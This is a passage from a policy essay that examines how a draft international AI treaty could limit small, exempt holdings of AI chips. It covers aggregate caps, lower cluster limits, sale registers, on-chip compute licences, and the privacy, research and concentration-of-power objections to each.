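An aggregate cap needn't involve a register of every small owner. Officials could work out the size of the exempt pool by subtraction:

- Exempt pool = chips made − chips in declared facilities − chips certified as destroyed

MIRI's draft provides for collecting most of the data this needs: monitoring of chip production, a register of covered clusters updated at least every 90 days, and certificates for destroyed chips. For tracking production, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that chip makers and their suppliers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which would check the reports with regular and surprise audits.

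Subtracting one huge number from another magnifies small errors. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million have other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. Most of these chips are probably in large data centres, but the untraced number is 42 times the higher cap and more than 5,000 times the lower one.

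An error of 1 per cent in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, nearly twice the cap for a Grok 4-sized run. To enforce the cap for 10²⁵ FLOP, officials could lose track of no more than one chip in 23,000. The method might work for chips made after a treaty begins, which would all have records from the factory onwards. For existing chips, it could show that the pool was far over the cap, but not that it was under it.

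Once the cap was full, officials would also have to decide who could have an exempt chip. They could sell permits, give each country a share or buy back old chips to make room. The draft has no such system. It lets its executive council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips made each year, but that power is meant to stop a country from building up enough production capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

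### A lower limit on each cluster

Scher and colleagues suggest 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. The head of the treaty's technical body could impose it immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. This power would be useful if someone invented a much more efficient way to train across small sites.

One cluster of eight H100s would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban, twice as long as a cluster of 16. For clusters that work together, the effect is mainly on the number of sites. By Sevilla's rule, a one-year run would need:

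| Training compute | Sites with a limit of 16 | Sites with a limit of 8 | H100s with a limit of 16 | H100s with a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 42 | 98 | 670 | 780 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,300 | 12,600 | 85,000 | 101,000 |

Six sites are hardly more difficult to manage than three. At the frontier, 7,300 extra sites would be a serious problem for a developer trying to keep a secret, though it would have to buy only about a fifth more chips. Halving the memory limit as well would make every site's model smaller, a penalty that Sevilla's rule doesn't include.

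A lower limit would also affect more legitimate owners, and the current one already affects a growing number of them. Rahman writes that standard research workstations with four to eight chips fall well below the limits. That is true of a server with eight H100s, which would still be exempt under a limit of 8. But eight of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips come to about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,536 gigabytes, which exceeds both current limits. A laboratory that replaces an eight-chip server with the latest model may then own a covered cluster.

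The same trend will eventually push gaming cards past the sales line. A card as fast as one H100 would bring ordinary shoppers into a system designed to leave them out. Raising the limits as chips improve would avoid that, but it would also let exempt clusters train more capable models. Explicitly excluding consumer cards would protect gamers more directly.

### Registering every sale

Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale but decided against it, mainly because they expect few loose chips to be missing after the initial count.

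The articles are stricter than this explanation. One forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the treaty's technical body has not authorised and tracked, though it presumes approval for sales among member states. It also requires inspectors to track every new AI chip until it reaches a declared cluster. Another article requires at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer.

The draft treaty's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors, and possibly any hardware that owners can repurpose for AI. Read literally, the treaty would require anyone selling an old graphics card to a friend to wait two weeks for permission, and would send every new card to a monitored data centre. The authors plainly don't intend this, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. But the annex would have to say which chips the sales rules cover, and that choice determines whether the treaty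 creates a full register of sales or almost none.

A register limited to data-centre chips would burden few private individuals. Each chip would have a serial number and a current owner, and a resale would count only after the register recorded it. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that such tracking works even when the threshold for a violation is very low, because officials follow every chip individually. Searching for hidden chips, however, gets harder as clusters get smaller. That is a good reason to start registering new chips early, since officials may later have to search for any chip sold untracked today.

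A register alone would not stop anyone from accumulating exempt chips, since an owner could record 160 chips in ten towns and still comply with the draft's rules. It would be much more useful with a per-owner cap, because the owner's entry would then show any breach.

### Limits built into future chips

Chip makers could also build the exemption's limits into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that gives each chip a limited number of operations. Once the chip has used them up, it stops until its owner gets a new licence. The design puts up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, which together would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area.

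Such allowances would make the aggregate cap a limit on computation instead of chips. A regulator could issue exempt owners enough operations for their ordinary work while keeping the yearly total below the amount needed for a banned run. Splitting chips among front companies wouldn't increase the total allowance, provided the licensing authority kept track of it.

However, no working prototype of on-chip metering exists. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to spread widely, so a programme would take about five and a half to eight years to have much effect. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit older chips faster, in one to two years after developing the technology, if governments already knew where the chips were. That estimate does not apply to the chips that matter most here, because governments do not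 know where they are.

The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and a regulator could adapt them sooner. But they were designed to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. They would be adequate for a cooperative cloud company but a poor defence against someone breaking the law.

Rahman discusses another mechanism that would restrict fast communication to approved groups of chips. He writes that it would directly block the exchanges that distributed training depends on. That seems doubtful for the networks he describes, because they exchange updates over ordinary internet connections at less than 40 megabits a second, and a restriction on fast links might not affect them. Licences that expire would stop scattered chips more reliably, since the chips would stop working regardless of their connections.

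### Privacy, research and power

The privacy objection is strongest against a register of small owners. A public list would tell thieves where to find half a million dollars' worth of chips, and a government could use a secret one to watch political opponents or journalists. Officials can reduce the risk by recording only data-centre chips, keeping addresses confidential and requiring a specific reason for each inspection. Counting chip-hours also reveals much less than reading a customer's work. These measures don't remove the objection, because even if one government keeps its promise not to misuse the database, the next could still misuse it.

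Rules against joining small holdings could also prevent training that protects privacy. Kryś and colleagues point out that training across scattered machines lets people use private data without sending it to a central company. Suppose ten hospitals each have four H100s and want to train a diagnostic model together without moving patient records out of any hospital. Under MIRI's draft, their 40 chips would become a covered cluster as soon as the hospitals used them together. The treaty's technical body can make exceptions for medical technology, but only to the limits on the size of a training run, not to the rules on where chips may be kept. A rule could let the hospitals keep their machines if they registered the project, since inspectors would then know about it.

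Researchers complain that every tighter limit adds paperwork for people who pose little danger. Under the draft treaty, training below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and owners whose chips have to move into a larger data centre could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider remote use too onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. That is a fair argument for people who only need computing time, but it is less convincing for engineers who study the hardware itself, or for a university that would have to pay for space in someone else's building. Public funding for the move would address much of the complaint and cost little compared with the rest of the treaty.

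The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. Limits on small holdings push computing into large facilities, which a few companies and governments control. A tight per-owner cap would make it more difficult to build the collectively owned models that Kryś and colleagues hope for, while a large technology company could register its data centres and continue.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the alternative is worse. Without the treaty, they write, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit abuse through international oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also point out that owners would keep their chips after moving them.

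Their reply depends on the treaty also stopping the largest developers. Under the draft, Google and a group of volunteers would face the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rules on small holdings would not give Google a lead in training. A national law that capped small holdings but let registered companies train models of any size would give those companies that lead, and the reply would not justify it.
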